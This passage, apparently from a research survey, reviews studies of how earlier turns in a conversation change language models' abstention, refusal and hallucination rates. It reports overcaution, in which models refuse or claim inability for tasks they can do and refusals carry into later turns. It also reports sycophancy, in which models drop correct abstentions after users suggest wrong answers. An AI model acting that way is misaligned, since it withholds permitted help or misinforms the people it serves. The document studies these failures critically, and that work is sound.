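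Search also makes models less likely to abstain. When asked to name two dragons that a cotton rat can eat, GPT-4o-mini without search replied that dragons are mythical. With search, it named two lizards, the Australian and the Chinese water dragon, and reversed the question by saying they might eat the rat. Across nine models, search lowered the average abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 54.7% to 47.7% and raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%.

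A run of answerable questions, for which searching works, could make the model more likely to keep searching and answering. The researchers interpret their result similarly, as a "snowball" of search patterns carried from one turn to the next. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the result may not apply to a chat without search, where the model can only answer from memory.

### Examples of "I don't know" in a prompt

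Sample questions with replies in a prompt resemble earlier turns, so their effect gives some idea of what earlier admissions of ignorance might do. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* compares a baseline prompt with two others. One tells the model that the question may be unanswerable, and to briefly explain why and reply "I don't know" if it is. The other adds five examples to this instruction.

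In three of the five examples, the reply is "I don't know". The questions are who will be president of the United States in 2050, what the capital of the moon is, and what the weather is like, with no place or time given. In the other two, the questions are who was president in 2010 and what the capital of France is, and the replies are ordinary answers. Every example includes a short explanation.

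The table shows how often six models abstained on unanswerable questions and how often they answered the answerable ones correctly, in percent.

| Model | Abstained, baseline | Abstained, instruction | Abstained, with examples | Correct, baseline | Correct, instruction | Correct, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.6 | 53.2 | 67.1 | 71.7 | 69.7 | 67.5 |
| o4-mini | 49.2 | 52.5 | 59.8 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 72.2 |
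| Kimi-K2 | 50.5 | 62.3 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 52.5 | 68.8 | 59.9 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 72.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 53.2 | 58.4 | 60.8 | 67.5 | 66.8 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.5 | 65.7 | 65.0 | 71.3 | 65.8 | 67.5 |
| Average | 50.2 | 60.2 | 63.4 | 71.4 | 69.9 | 69.6 |

The instruction raised the average abstention rate by 10 points, and adding examples of abstention raised it by about 3 more, or about 1 more without GPT-4o-mini. The effect of the examples varied by model. They raised abstention by 14 points on GPT-4o-mini and 7 on o4-mini, but lowered it by 9 on Qwen3. The changes for the other three models were within the margin of error, which is about 5.6 points for a difference between two prompts on 594 unanswerable questions if we treat the two runs as independent.

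The examples reduced correct answers only slightly. Average accuracy on answerable questions was 0.3 percentage points lower with them than with the instruction alone, or about two questions in 594. This was the lowest average of any prompt, so the researchers suggest that the examples may lead to over-abstention. But they don't report how many of the lost correct answers became abstentions and how many became false answers.

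Compared with the baseline, the instruction produced almost seven more abstentions on unanswerable questions for every correct answer lost on answerable ones. This is much better than plain permission did on PopQA, where about a third of GPT-5 mini's removed answers were correct. The type of question probably explains much of the difference. The wording of a question about the 2050 election shows that the event hasn't happened yet, but the wording of "What is Christoph Schlingensief's occupation?" doesn't show whether a particular model can answer correctly, so examples like these may help much less with obscure facts.

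GPT-4o-mini may also have abstained more because it searched less. The researchers calculated how many tokens the model used per correct reply or justified abstention, counting each search as 500 tokens. This number fell from 828 to 347 with the instruction and to 270 with the examples. Without search, the model abstained on 53.5% of the unanswerable questions, almost exactly its rate with search and the instruction. The instruction may therefore have done little more than discourage searching. The examples raised the rate to 67.1%, so they must have had some other effect as well.

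The examples differ from earlier turns because the researchers put them in the system prompt, as standing instructions, rather than in the assistant's own turns. The researchers also tested the examples only in combination with an explicit instruction to say "I don't know". In an ordinary chat, earlier admissions of ignorance come without such an instruction.

The content of the examples also matters. Each "I don't know" follows a question for which it is the right response, and two of those questions have a close counterpart with a real answer. For example, a question about the capital of the moon appears next to one about the capital of France, which shows the model when to answer and when not to. Three admissions of ignorance about real people's occupations show only that the assistant didn't know. They might make the model less likely to answer without making it better at distinguishing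 questions it can answer from those it can't.

### Scripted admissions and confident answers

No published study seems to have run a comparison like the earlier example, in which the question about Schlingensief follows either admissions of ignorance or correct answers about Ida Noddack and two others. None seems to have run a version with false answers either.

Şenol's experiment with mathematics problems is similar in one respect, because Mistral-7B may have copied its earlier requests for more information. But the earlier requests and the final one concerned the same problem, so the model might instead have misjudged whether that problem was complete. That can't happen when the final question is about a different person.

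There is more evidence on confident answers, but it concerns claims about the final question. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, a confident claim in an earlier assistant turn lowered abstention by 31.9 percentage points for Gemma and 6.7 for gpt-oss when the search results neither supported nor contradicted the claim. Such claims, which a later section covers, give the model a possible answer to repeat, whereas naming Noddack's profession gives it no information about Schlingensief's.

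Scripted admissions of ignorance could either increase or reduce how often a model abstains. A model that continues the pattern would abstain more. But if it recognises the earlier questions as easy, it might treat "I don't know" as a mistake and answer the next one more readily. It might also judge each question separately. The same model could react differently to different questions, and the effects could cancel out in the average.

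### A refusal before an unrelated question

Jordan (2026) tested policy refusals more directly in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, a study of nine commercial models. It mainly examines whether a model grants a small request more readily after refusing a larger version of it, but it also includes two useful controls. In one, the model first refuses a request on a different topic. In the other, it first answers a harmless question on the same topic as the final question.

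In each of the 60 final questions, the user asks for an opinion about an institution, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about problems it has known about for years. For the unrelated refusal, the user might first ask the model to rank every major airline by how dangerous its safety culture is, declare the ranking objectively correct, and call anyone who disagrees a fool or brainwashed. After the model replies, the user asks the question about advertising agencies.

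The design meets several of the conditions for a fair test. The final question and the system prompt stayed the same, each model wrote its own replies, and Jordan ran every question ten times in each condition. Jordan compared each question's results across conditions and corrected for the number of models. Two other language models graded the final reply without seeing the earlier turns, and a question counted as answered only if both agreed.

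The unrelated refusal lowered the share of questions answered by five models, by 11.8 to 30.5 percentage points. It raised the share for two others, from 29.3% to about 46% for Opus 5 and from 6.5% to about 17% for Opus 4.5. The remaining two showed no significant change. The 30.5-point drop, which the paper gives for Haiku 4.5, needs checking because it is larger than the 29.8% share of questions that the model answered in a fresh chat.

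Models can therefore answer fewer questions on one topic after a refusal on another, but the refusal may not be the cause, because an ordinary question and answer earlier in the conversation also made them less likely to give an opinion. The table shows the percentage of final questions they answered.

| Model | Fresh chat | After an answered question | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | −18.5 |
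| Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | −3.7 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | −6.2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | −15.6 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | −29.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | −17.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | −34.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | −24.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | −10.5 |

All nine models answered less often after the harmless question, and the change was significant for seven. The average drop was 17.8 points, well within the range of drops after an unrelated refusal. On the five models, any earlier exchange might have had a similar effect, whether the model had refused or answered. Jordan notes that the study did not include a conversation history with a harmless question on a different topic, which would separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of changing the subject.

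The drop after a harmless question also shows that answering once doesn't always make a model more likely to answer again. The question about advertising agencies came after one about the services such agencies offer. This factual exchange might make an unsupported verdict seem out of place, although the experiment does not test this explanation. In the search experiment, by contrast, answerable questions made GPT-4o-mini abstain less. The two studies differ in the models, the final questions and the number of earlier turns, so the result of one may not hold in the other.

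The explanation that any earlier turn lowers the share doesn't hold for Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, because an answered question made them less willing to reply and an unrelated refusal made them more willing. Jordan suggests that after the model has declined something extreme, a modest request may look reasonable by contrast. This is a guess from behaviour alone, but the result rules out a general rule that refusals lead to more refusals.

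The study is relevant to abstention as well as policy refusals. For 53 of the 60 final questions, the models' stated reasons for refusing in a fresh chat were about knowledge, such as having no basis for a verdict. Their earlier refusals may also have had mixed reasons, since the large requests asked for both an insult and an objective ranking that nobody could support. But the grading counts abstentions, policy refusals, requests for clarification and heavily hedged replies all as "not answered", so it can't show whether a refusal on one topic led the model to claim ignorance on the next.

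These opinion questions also have no answer key. If a model stops naming the least honest funeral provider, it is unclear whether it has withheld a correct answer or avoided a false one. The experiment therefore measures willingness to answer, not over-abstention. Repeating it with factual questions, such as those about dates or occupations, would make it possible to measure both.

Jordan cites two earlier findings on requests a model should refuse. In multilingual tests by Singhania and colleagues, users' attempts to obtain harmful content succeeded in 54.7% of conversations, but in only 6.6% of those that began with a refusal. The requests that drew an early refusal may have been more obviously harmful, which would explain part of the gap. Wei and colleagues placed scripted refusals in the prompt and also found fewer harmful replies, which is better evidence that refusals can cause further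 refusals. In both studies, the later requests were also harmful, so the model should have refused them regardless of any earlier refusal.

### Refusals in a long conversation

Repeated refusals in one chat are weak evidence that earlier refusals make later ones more likely if the user keeps returning to the same sensitive subject. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated users who became increasingly hostile while discussing a moral problem, and found that chatbots often gave shallow or repetitive replies. The simulated users deliberately pressed the same point harder, so some repetition was to be expected. The experiment was not meant to test how the chatbots would reply to an unrelated, harmless question.

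Lee (2025) makes a stronger claim about accumulation in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, based on an 86-turn conversation in Korean with an unnamed commercial model. Lee labelled each reply as normal performance, talk about the model's own role, or "functional refusal", which is a claim that the model can't do something it should be able to do. Lee calls the pattern "learned incapacity", by analogy with learned helplessness, the tendency of people or animals to stop trying after events they could not control.

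The conversation illustrates how a policy refusal can look like an admission of ignorance. Early on, the model analysed the prospects of recruitment start-ups in Korea in some detail. When the user later asked it to judge its own provider critically, it said it had no internal documents and so no basis for a judgement. It had not needed such documents for other companies, and it agreed that an outsider would find this obviously inconsistent. The model may really have lacked the knowledge, but its reply may also have resulted from a rule or from caution about legal risks.

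Most replies in the first 30 or so turns were normal. After that, functional refusals and talk about the model's role became more common. Lee interprets this as a sign that the accumulated conversation influenced later replies. But questions about the provider also became more common as the conversation went on, so a model that judged every question separately could produce the same rise.

The choice of conversation makes this rise even less informative. Lee looked for sessions in which an early refusal was followed by a stable pattern of similar replies, so the chosen session was bound to show that pattern. The user also pressed the model on its contradictions, which is a separate influence on its replies. Some labels are also hard to reconcile with the definition of a functional refusal. For example, Lee counts a reply as one although, in the quoted part, the model agrees that the user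 had good reason to feel pushed towards a paid service.

Lee also describes the pattern with a formula. The tendency to refuse is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(A − C))),

where A is the pressure from the model's policies, C is its ability to do the task and β determines how strongly the difference matters. If A and C are equal, P is 0.5, and it rises as the pressure grows. Lee estimated the difference A − C at each turn from the labels, assuming that it changes gradually. The estimated difference rises later in the conversation, but it could hardly do otherwise, since the labels already show more refusals there. The formula therefore summarises the labels without providing independent evidence that pressure builds up.

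Lee presents the study as a source of hypotheses and makes no claim about causes or how common the pattern is. To test the main hypothesis, the user could ask about the recruitment start-ups again after the refusals, and ask the questions about the provider in a fresh chat. If the model then declined the harmless question it had answered earlier, but still answered it in other long chats without refusals, this would be evidence that refusals carry over to later questions. If it declined only the questions about its provider, and did so equally often in a fresh chat, the subject would be enough to explain the refusals.

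## Effects of conversation length, topic and earlier mistakes

A longer conversation can make a model abstain more or less often, depending on the model and on what the earlier turns contain. Earlier mistakes about the subject of the final question seem to do more harm than length alone.

### Four kinds of history before a yes-or-no question

Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, tested three small open models on 999 questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Each conversation had 1, 6, 11, 16 or 21 user turns and ended with a BoolQ question. The final message always allowed three replies, "YES", "NO" and "I don't know", so the permission to abstain stayed the same. One of the questions was whether ethanol takes more energy to make than it produces. The earlier turns could take four forms:

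- In a procedural history, the user asks the model to confirm instructions, such as reading the question carefully.
- In an on-topic history, the user asks about related terms, such as "biofuels".
- In an underspecified history, the user asks the same things about invented terms, made by adding acronyms to words from the topic.
- A misleading history also has invented terms, but it leans towards the wrong answer. If the correct answer is yes, the user asks for a harsh, critical rule about the term and a promise not to say "Yes" just to please.

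The models differed greatly even in a fresh chat. The table shows their replies in percent, with hallucination rates calculated from the rounded figures.

| Model | Correct | False | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72 | 19 | 10 | 66 |
| Phi-4-mini | 61 | 38 | 1 | 97 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 14 | 44 | 42 | 51 |

DeepSeek's results are hard to interpret. Only 24% of the answers it gave were correct, whereas random guessing would get about 50% on yes-or-no questions. Something other than a lack of knowledge probably lowered its score, perhaps trouble with the reply format. That might also explain why its accuracy improved most after the procedural history, in which the user rehearses the format with the model.

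### What the regression coefficients mean

Neergaard and colleagues used a regression to compare both abstentions and correct answers with false answers. The next table shows how the ratio of abstentions to false answers changed as the conversation grew longer. A positive number means more abstentions per false answer.

| History | Phi-4-mini | DeepSeek-LLM-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | +0.043 | −0.029 | +0.046 |
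| On topic | +0.033 | +0.051 | −0.079 |
| Underspecified | +0.051 | +0.081 | −0.069 |
| Misleading | +0.052 | +0.056 | −0.069 |

All twelve effects are statistically significant, but their directions differ. Phi-4-mini abstained more as each of the four histories grew. DeepSeek abstained less as the procedural history grew and more as the other three did, while Qwen2.5 did the opposite.

The coefficient for Qwen2.5 after misleading turns is −0.069, so each added unit of length multiplied its ratio of abstentions to false answers by about 0.93 (e^−0.069), a drop of about 7%. In a fresh chat, Qwen2.5 abstained about 10 times for every 19 false answers. One more unit would reduce that to about 9.3 abstentions for every 19 false answers.

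Neergaard and colleagues do not state the unit they use for conversation length, so the size of the total effect is uncertain. Going from 1 to 21 turns lowers the number of abstentions per false answer by about a quarter if one unit is five turns, or by about three quarters if it is a single turn. With a five-turn unit, their coefficients fit their observation that the procedural history goes from harming Qwen2.5's accuracy to helping it by 21 turns.

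### When false answers replace abstentions

After misleading turns, the second coefficient for Qwen2.5 was also negative, at −0.015, so correct answers became rarer relative to false ones. Neergaard and colleagues consider this combination the most dangerous result in their study. Qwen2.5 gave more false answers and fewer warnings, whereas abstaining more often could have protected the user. The change was gradual, so a user would have trouble noticing it.

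The harm may be small, however. Combining the coefficients with the fresh-chat percentages gives a rough estimate of Qwen2.5's replies after 21 turns of a misleading conversation. False answers rise from 19% to about 20% if the coefficients are per five turns, and to about 25% if they are per turn. In both cases, the additional false answers replace abstentions, and the share of correct answers hardly changes.

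Abstaining less is not always harmful. Qwen2.5 also abstained less as the on-topic history grew, but by the same calculation it gave more correct answers and slightly fewer false ones than in a fresh chat.

More abstentions do not always protect the user either. The coefficients for Phi-4-mini imply that after five misleading turns, correct answers fell from 61% to about 48%, while false answers fell only from 38% to about 34%. These estimates are rough because the 1% abstention rate in a fresh chat is rounded, but correct answers fall more than false ones for any rate that rounds to 1%. Neergaard and colleagues describe the extra abstentions as an adaptive safety response, but Phi-4-mini probably withheld many answers that it would have got right.

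### Why the longer chats differ in more than length

Longer versions of each history also had new content. The procedural history is meant to test length alone, but in its fourth turn the user asks the model to confirm that it won't guess if it doesn't know. Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5 may have abstained more because of this request. By turn 19, the user also asks the model to avoid hedging in the final answer.

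The on-topic history can reveal the answer to the final question. For the question about ethanol, the related terms are "biofuels", "ethanol", "energy balance" and "energy return on investment". Only the longest version of the history includes a question about energy return on investment, and a good explanation of that term in the context of renewable energy might well answer the final question.

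The underspecified history may contain admissions of ignorance, because a model that doesn't recognise an invented term could say so. It could also make up a definition. If Phi-4-mini tended to admit ignorance and Qwen2.5 tended to invent definitions, and each copied its own earlier behaviour, their abstention rates would move in opposite directions, as they did in the results. This is a guess, because Neergaard and colleagues do not report the earlier replies.

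The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the same script can affect models differently, but weak evidence about the effect of conversation length. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, the content of the chat history also determined whether GPT-4o-mini abstained less as the conversation grew. Neergaard and colleagues could not afford to test large commercial models, so the results may not apply to them.

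### Detailed answers after related questions

*KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 801 questions about medicine, finance and law that need an answer of about a paragraph. Each model answered every question in a new chat and again after one to four related questions and its own replies to them.

One language model split each answer into separate statements, and another judged whether a reference answer supported each statement, contradicted it or did neither. The factual score is the harmonic mean of the share of statements that the reference supports and the share of required facts that the answer covers. The contradiction score is the corresponding mean for contradictions. SimpleQA's F-score is also a harmonic mean. The table shows both scores for six models in percent.

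| Model | Factual score, fresh chat | Factual score, after related questions | Contradiction score, fresh chat | Contradiction score, after related questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.2 | 27.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4 | 22.1 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 29.0 | 28.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.3 | 19.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.1 | 21.4 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 22.8 | 21.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

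The factual score fell for 12 of the 13 models, significantly for 9 of them. The contradiction score rose for 11, but only 3 of these increases were significant. Contradictions were rare in both conditions, so the tests had little power to detect a change. The newest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was almost unaffected.

A model's factual score can fall in a longer chat even when its answers cover just as many of the required facts. DeepSeek-V3 covered 49% of them both in a fresh chat and after related questions. Its score fell because the reference supported only 16% of its statements after related questions, compared with 21% in a fresh chat. Most of the other statements were neither supported nor contradicted, so they could have been true but unnecessary. Much of the drop came from the answers becoming less focused.

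It is also hard to tell from the scores how often a model abstained. A reply of "I don't know" would score zero for facts and zero for contradictions, so a model that abstained more would seem both less factual and less prone to contradictions.

Chen and colleagues then tested the effect of length by giving Qwen-2.5-7B different amounts of the same conversation before the final question. With more history, the model used more words for each correct fact. Its factual score fell only slightly, and its contradictions showed no clear pattern. These results suggest that a longer conversation mainly makes answers wordier.

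### The same text in one message

Chen and colleagues also joined the earlier turns and the final question into one long user message and asked the model to write the last answer again. The model's factual score rose above that of a fresh chat, and it used fewer words per correct fact, but it contradicted the reference more often.

They conclude that the chat format makes the model more cautious and wordy. This is plausible, since the role markers show which text came from the assistant, and a model may treat its own earlier replies differently from text a user has pasted in. However, the joined version also included an instruction to regenerate the answer, so format was not the only difference between the two versions. The experiment also did not count abstentions, so "cautious" describes the overall pattern of scores.

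This is a reason to test conversation history by sending each turn as a separate message with its proper role. If a tester pastes the whole conversation into one prompt, the rate of false answers might differ from what users get in a real chat.

### Planted errors and borrowed histories

To test the effect of mistakes directly, Chen and colleagues chose 85 questions that GPT-4o answered well in a fresh chat, with a factual score of at least 60% and no contradictions. They then changed the turn before the final question to contain correct but unrelated information, a false, unrelated statement, or a false statement about the same subject.

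GPT-4o's factual score fell and its contradictions increased from each version to the next. Related errors did by far the most damage, and they also made the answers much longer relative to the number of correct facts. An error about the same subject can supply a false premise for the final answer, while an unrelated error must affect it less directly, perhaps by making the earlier conversation look unreliable.

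The choice of questions exaggerates part of the effect. None of the 85 answers contained a contradiction in a fresh chat, so changing the conversation could only raise the number of contradictions or leave it unchanged. This selection does not explain why related errors did more harm than unrelated ones, because all three versions used the same questions.

Correct earlier answers can help a model answer later questions. For 100 finance questions, people used search engines and other tools to write well-supported answers to the earlier questions. When these answers replaced Qwen-2.5-7B's own, the model did better on the final question than it did with its original history or in a fresh chat. The human answers may have supplied facts the model needed, so the gain does not prove that correct answers make a model more careful in general.

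In another experiment, weaker models gave more correct facts and fewer contradictions when given histories written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o also gave more correct facts when given histories written by Qwen-2.5-7B, but it gave many more contradictions. A strong model can therefore make more mistakes when it continues a weaker model's conversation, for instance after a user switches models partway through a chat.

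Chen and colleagues told Qwen-2.5-32B that it could consult the conversation but should rely mainly on its own knowledge. This barely changed its contradiction score, which went from 3.12% to 3.05%, or its factual score, which went from 22.1% to 21.9%. When the model first selected the useful parts of the history and answered from those, its factual score rose to 24.1%, but its contradiction score hardly changed, at 3.19%.

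### False claims in later turns

If errors carry forward, false claims should become more common as a conversation continues. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found such a rise in conversations about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines. Their 950 opening questions covered these three fields and coding. A language model played the user and wrote two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three turns. The model being tested had to cite a source for every factual claim, and an automatic judge looked up the source.

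The judge counted a claim as a hallucination if its source did not exist, the citation was wrong or the source did not fully support the claim. The hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims counted this way. For coding, it is the share of replies that contained an invented package, installation command or function. The table shows rates for some of the leading models of late 2025, averaged over the four fields and three turns.

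| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 58.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 75.8% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76.8% | not tested |

These figures are not comparable to the hallucination rate used for SimpleQA. They leave out abstentions, because the judge checks only claims with citations, and they count true statements with faulty citations as failures. In the legal questions, for example, a correct description of a ruling failed if the citation gave the wrong year. The questions were deliberately hard, and half of the research questions came from rarely cited papers.

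Reasoning helped some models more than others. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate of false claims was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% at the medium setting and 25.7% at the highest. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. More reasoning also led to longer replies with more claims, so a reply can contain more false claims even when the rate does not rise.

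Web search removed most invented references but a smaller share of unsupported claims. On research questions, GPT-5.2 gave faulty references for 28.1% of its claims without search and 6.4% with it. The share of claims that the source did not support fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. But with search, GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude's rate on coding rose from 25.7% to 29.0%.

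Fan and colleagues attribute the rise over three turns to models building on their own earlier mistakes. As evidence, they count how many of the wrong references in a model's first reply to a research question were repeated later. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166 (about 20%), while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%). Five of the seven models in this count repeated fewer than 10%.

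Repeated references therefore cannot account for most later errors, though a model can also build on a false claim without citing its source again. Later questions may also have been harder, since each follow-up grew out of the conversation and may have asked for more obscure details. In coding, error rates fell over the three turns, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the tasks becoming narrower. If the narrower tasks were easier, harder questions could likewise raise the rate in law. To isolate the effect of earlier mistakes, a tester would have to ask the third question in a fresh chat and add any missing context to the question.

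Fan and colleagues also studied abstention using 350 short questions with no earlier conversation. Some questions were about invented artworks and research papers, and others were about real but obscure ones. Models abstained more on the invented items and gave more false answers about the real ones, possibly because their training data included traces of the real items, which the models treated as enough to answer. Obscure real subjects are therefore a likely source of the first mistake in a conversation.

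Results on the short questions also add to the mixed evidence on how reasoning affects abstention. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek tended to abstain less with reasoning.

### How an early guess becomes a premise

Users often give the details of a task over several turns. Suppose a user first asks, "How many days will it take Ana to read her book?" The question has no answer yet, but the model assumes a book of 300 pages and 30 pages a day, and replies that it will take 10 days. The user then says that the book has 420 pages. The model divides 420 by the 30 pages a day it assumed earlier and replies that it will take 14 days.

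The model guessed the figure of 30 pages a day, which now appears twice in the conversation history, in calculations that look complete. The user never mentioned it. When the user adds that Ana reads 20 pages every morning and 15 every evening, the correct answer is 12 days, but a model that still relies on its earlier figure may repeat 14. If the model had asked for the number of pages and Ana's reading speed in its first reply, it would not have needed to guess.

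Laban and colleagues (2025) called this problem getting lost in conversation. They split complete tasks into pieces and gave the model either all the pieces in a single message or one piece per turn, with the model replying each time. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces results for 13 models on mathematics, code, database queries and calls to software functions. On average, the models kept between 56% and 70% of their single-message accuracy when the pieces came one at a time.

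The pieces were the same in both conditions, so a badly worded task cannot explain the gap. The models also usually failed to point out that information was missing. Li and colleagues withheld some pieces and had GPT-4o judge whether the last reply said that the task was not yet solvable. GPT-4.1's reply did so in 33.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 35.6%.

### Training a model to wait

Ordinary training can make models more prone to answer prematurely. If training rewards only correct solutions, a model loses nothing by attempting one at every turn, much as a test-taker loses nothing by guessing when wrong answers and blanks both score zero. Li and colleagues therefore added a reward for abstaining while a task is incomplete.

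The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In most training conversations, the user gives every piece of the task, and a correct final answer earns 1 point. In the others, the user stops before giving them all, and the model earns 1 point only if its last reply contains the word "Abstain". The model writes all its own earlier replies, so it can learn how an early guess affects its chance of a reward later.

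Long conversations are hard to learn from at first because the model rarely reaches a correct answer. Training therefore starts with the whole task in one message, then splits it into two pieces and gradually up to five. The model advances when its average reward reaches 80% of what it earned when given the whole task.

Li and colleagues trained three Qwen models on mathematics and coding problems. The table shows the percentage of its single-message accuracy that each model kept when it received a problem one piece at a time, and the percentage of incomplete problems on which it abstained.

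| Model | Accuracy kept, before | Accuracy kept, after | Abstained on incomplete tasks, before | Abstained on incomplete tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 75.1 | 33.5 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.6 | 76.4 | 30.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 | 71.9 | 23.0 | 68.4 |

Averaged over the four kinds of task, Qwen3-8B's accuracy with one piece per turn rose from 51% to 61% after training. Its accuracy with all the pieces in one message stayed at about 81%, so the rise in the share of accuracy kept did not come from the model getting worse at complete tasks. It also improved on database queries and function calls, which were not part of the training.

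Li and colleagues also varied the share of incomplete conversations in the training of Qwen3-1.7B.

| Share of incomplete conversations | Accuracy kept | Abstained on incomplete tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 69.5% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 80.3% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Training on conversations alone, with no reward for abstaining, raised retained accuracy by 5.5 points but made the model abstain less on incomplete tasks. Adding a small share of incomplete conversations raised retained accuracy by another 7.6 points. This supports the idea that waiting prevents harmful guesses, but only indirectly, because Li and colleagues did not count how many early guesses reappeared in final answers.

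When half of the training conversations were incomplete, the model abstained on 93% of incomplete tasks but kept only 27% of its accuracy on complete ones. Abstaining is easier to learn than solving a problem, so the model overused it. In Şenol's experiment, Mistral-7B failed in a similar way without such training when it kept asking for information the user had already given.

The training teaches a model to detect when the user has left something out, which is different from detecting that the model lacks a fact. A question about Christoph Schlingensief's occupation is complete from the start, so waiting for another message would not help. Li and colleagues leave factual questions to future work, so it is unknown whether a model trained this way would also abstain more often when it lacks a fact.

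## Effects of user suggestions, insistence and earlier confident claims

Models often stop abstaining when the user suggests an answer, even a wrong one, and a confident claim earlier in the chat can keep them from abstaining. However, some models abstain more when a user insists on a claim.

Suppose a model says it doesn't know Christoph Schlingensief's occupation, and the user asks, "Could he have been an architect?" The model can repeat that it doesn't know, agree that he was an architect, or give the correct answer, "director". The user's question names a wrong answer, whereas the misleading conversations in Neergaard and colleagues' experiment only pointed towards one.

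### Sycophancy and abstention

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. In a typical test, researchers ask a model questions, dispute its correct answers and count how often it gives in. This design leaves out abstentions. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), for example, describes a test that keeps only the questions a model answers correctly before any pressure. *SPINE* (2026) describes a test with longer conversations that counts a collapse only if the model first stated the correct position. All other first replies are recorded as "turn-1 ignorance", so an admission of not knowing and a false answer could be grouped together.

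Some tests also count every change of answer as a failure. *FIGS* (2026) criticises an earlier benchmark, SycEval, for doing this, because a model may have good reasons to change its answer. The problem is greater for abstentions, since a model that stops abstaining may give the correct answer. When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option from questions on which models had abstained, about two thirds of the new answers were correct.

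A test of sycophancy and abstention therefore needs questions on which the model abstains at first, with the user then suggesting a correct answer in some chats and a wrong one in others. It should also count correct answers that turn into abstentions separately from those that turn into false answers, because both are losses but only false answers misinform the user.

### One wrong suggestion per turn

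*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models would continue to abstain while the user repeatedly offered wrong answers. The medical questions came from MedQA (the American licensing exam), MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) and difficult real cases published in the journals of the American Medical Association (JAMA).

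The researchers replaced the correct answer to each multiple-choice question with "None of the above", which became the right choice. In the first turn, the model chose between "None of the above" and one wrong answer. If it chose "None of the above", the next turn introduced another wrong answer, and the model could keep its choice or switch. The conversation ended when the model switched or the wrong answers ran out. A second version used the correct answer in place of "None of the above" and tested whether the model would keep choosing it when given the same kind of suggestions.

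The main measure is the survival rate, the share of all questions on which the model has made the right choice at every turn so far. For n questions and T turns, it is

C_T = (1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ₁ × sᵢ₂ × … × sᵢT),

where sᵢₜ is 1 if the model makes the right choice on question i at turn t, and 0 otherwise. A single 0 makes the whole product 0, so a model gets no credit for a question once it has switched. The table shows an invented example with ten questions.

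| | After 1 wrong answer | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions still on "None of the above" | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Survival rate | 80% | 60% | 50% |

The final rate of 50% includes two questions on which the model never chose "None of the above". Five of its eight abstentions (63%) lasted. To measure how well abstentions hold up, testers should divide the last survival rate by the first, because the final rate can also be low when a model rarely abstains to begin with.

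On MedQA, the models kept "None of the above" through all the suggestions on an average of 25.0% of the questions, and kept the correct answer on 41.0%. GPT-5.2 did much better, at 69.5% and 89.8%. Even so, a small chance of switching at each turn adds up over several turns. If a question has three wrong answers, a model that rejects each one 89% of the time will reject all three only about 70% of the time.

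### Was the fall in abstention measured correctly?

Guo and colleagues compare these results with a single-shot version, in which the model sees all the choices at once. They report that on MedQA, offering the choices one at a time lowered accuracy by 16.4 percentage points and abstention by 32.4. They conclude that models stick to an abstention less consistently than to a correct answer.

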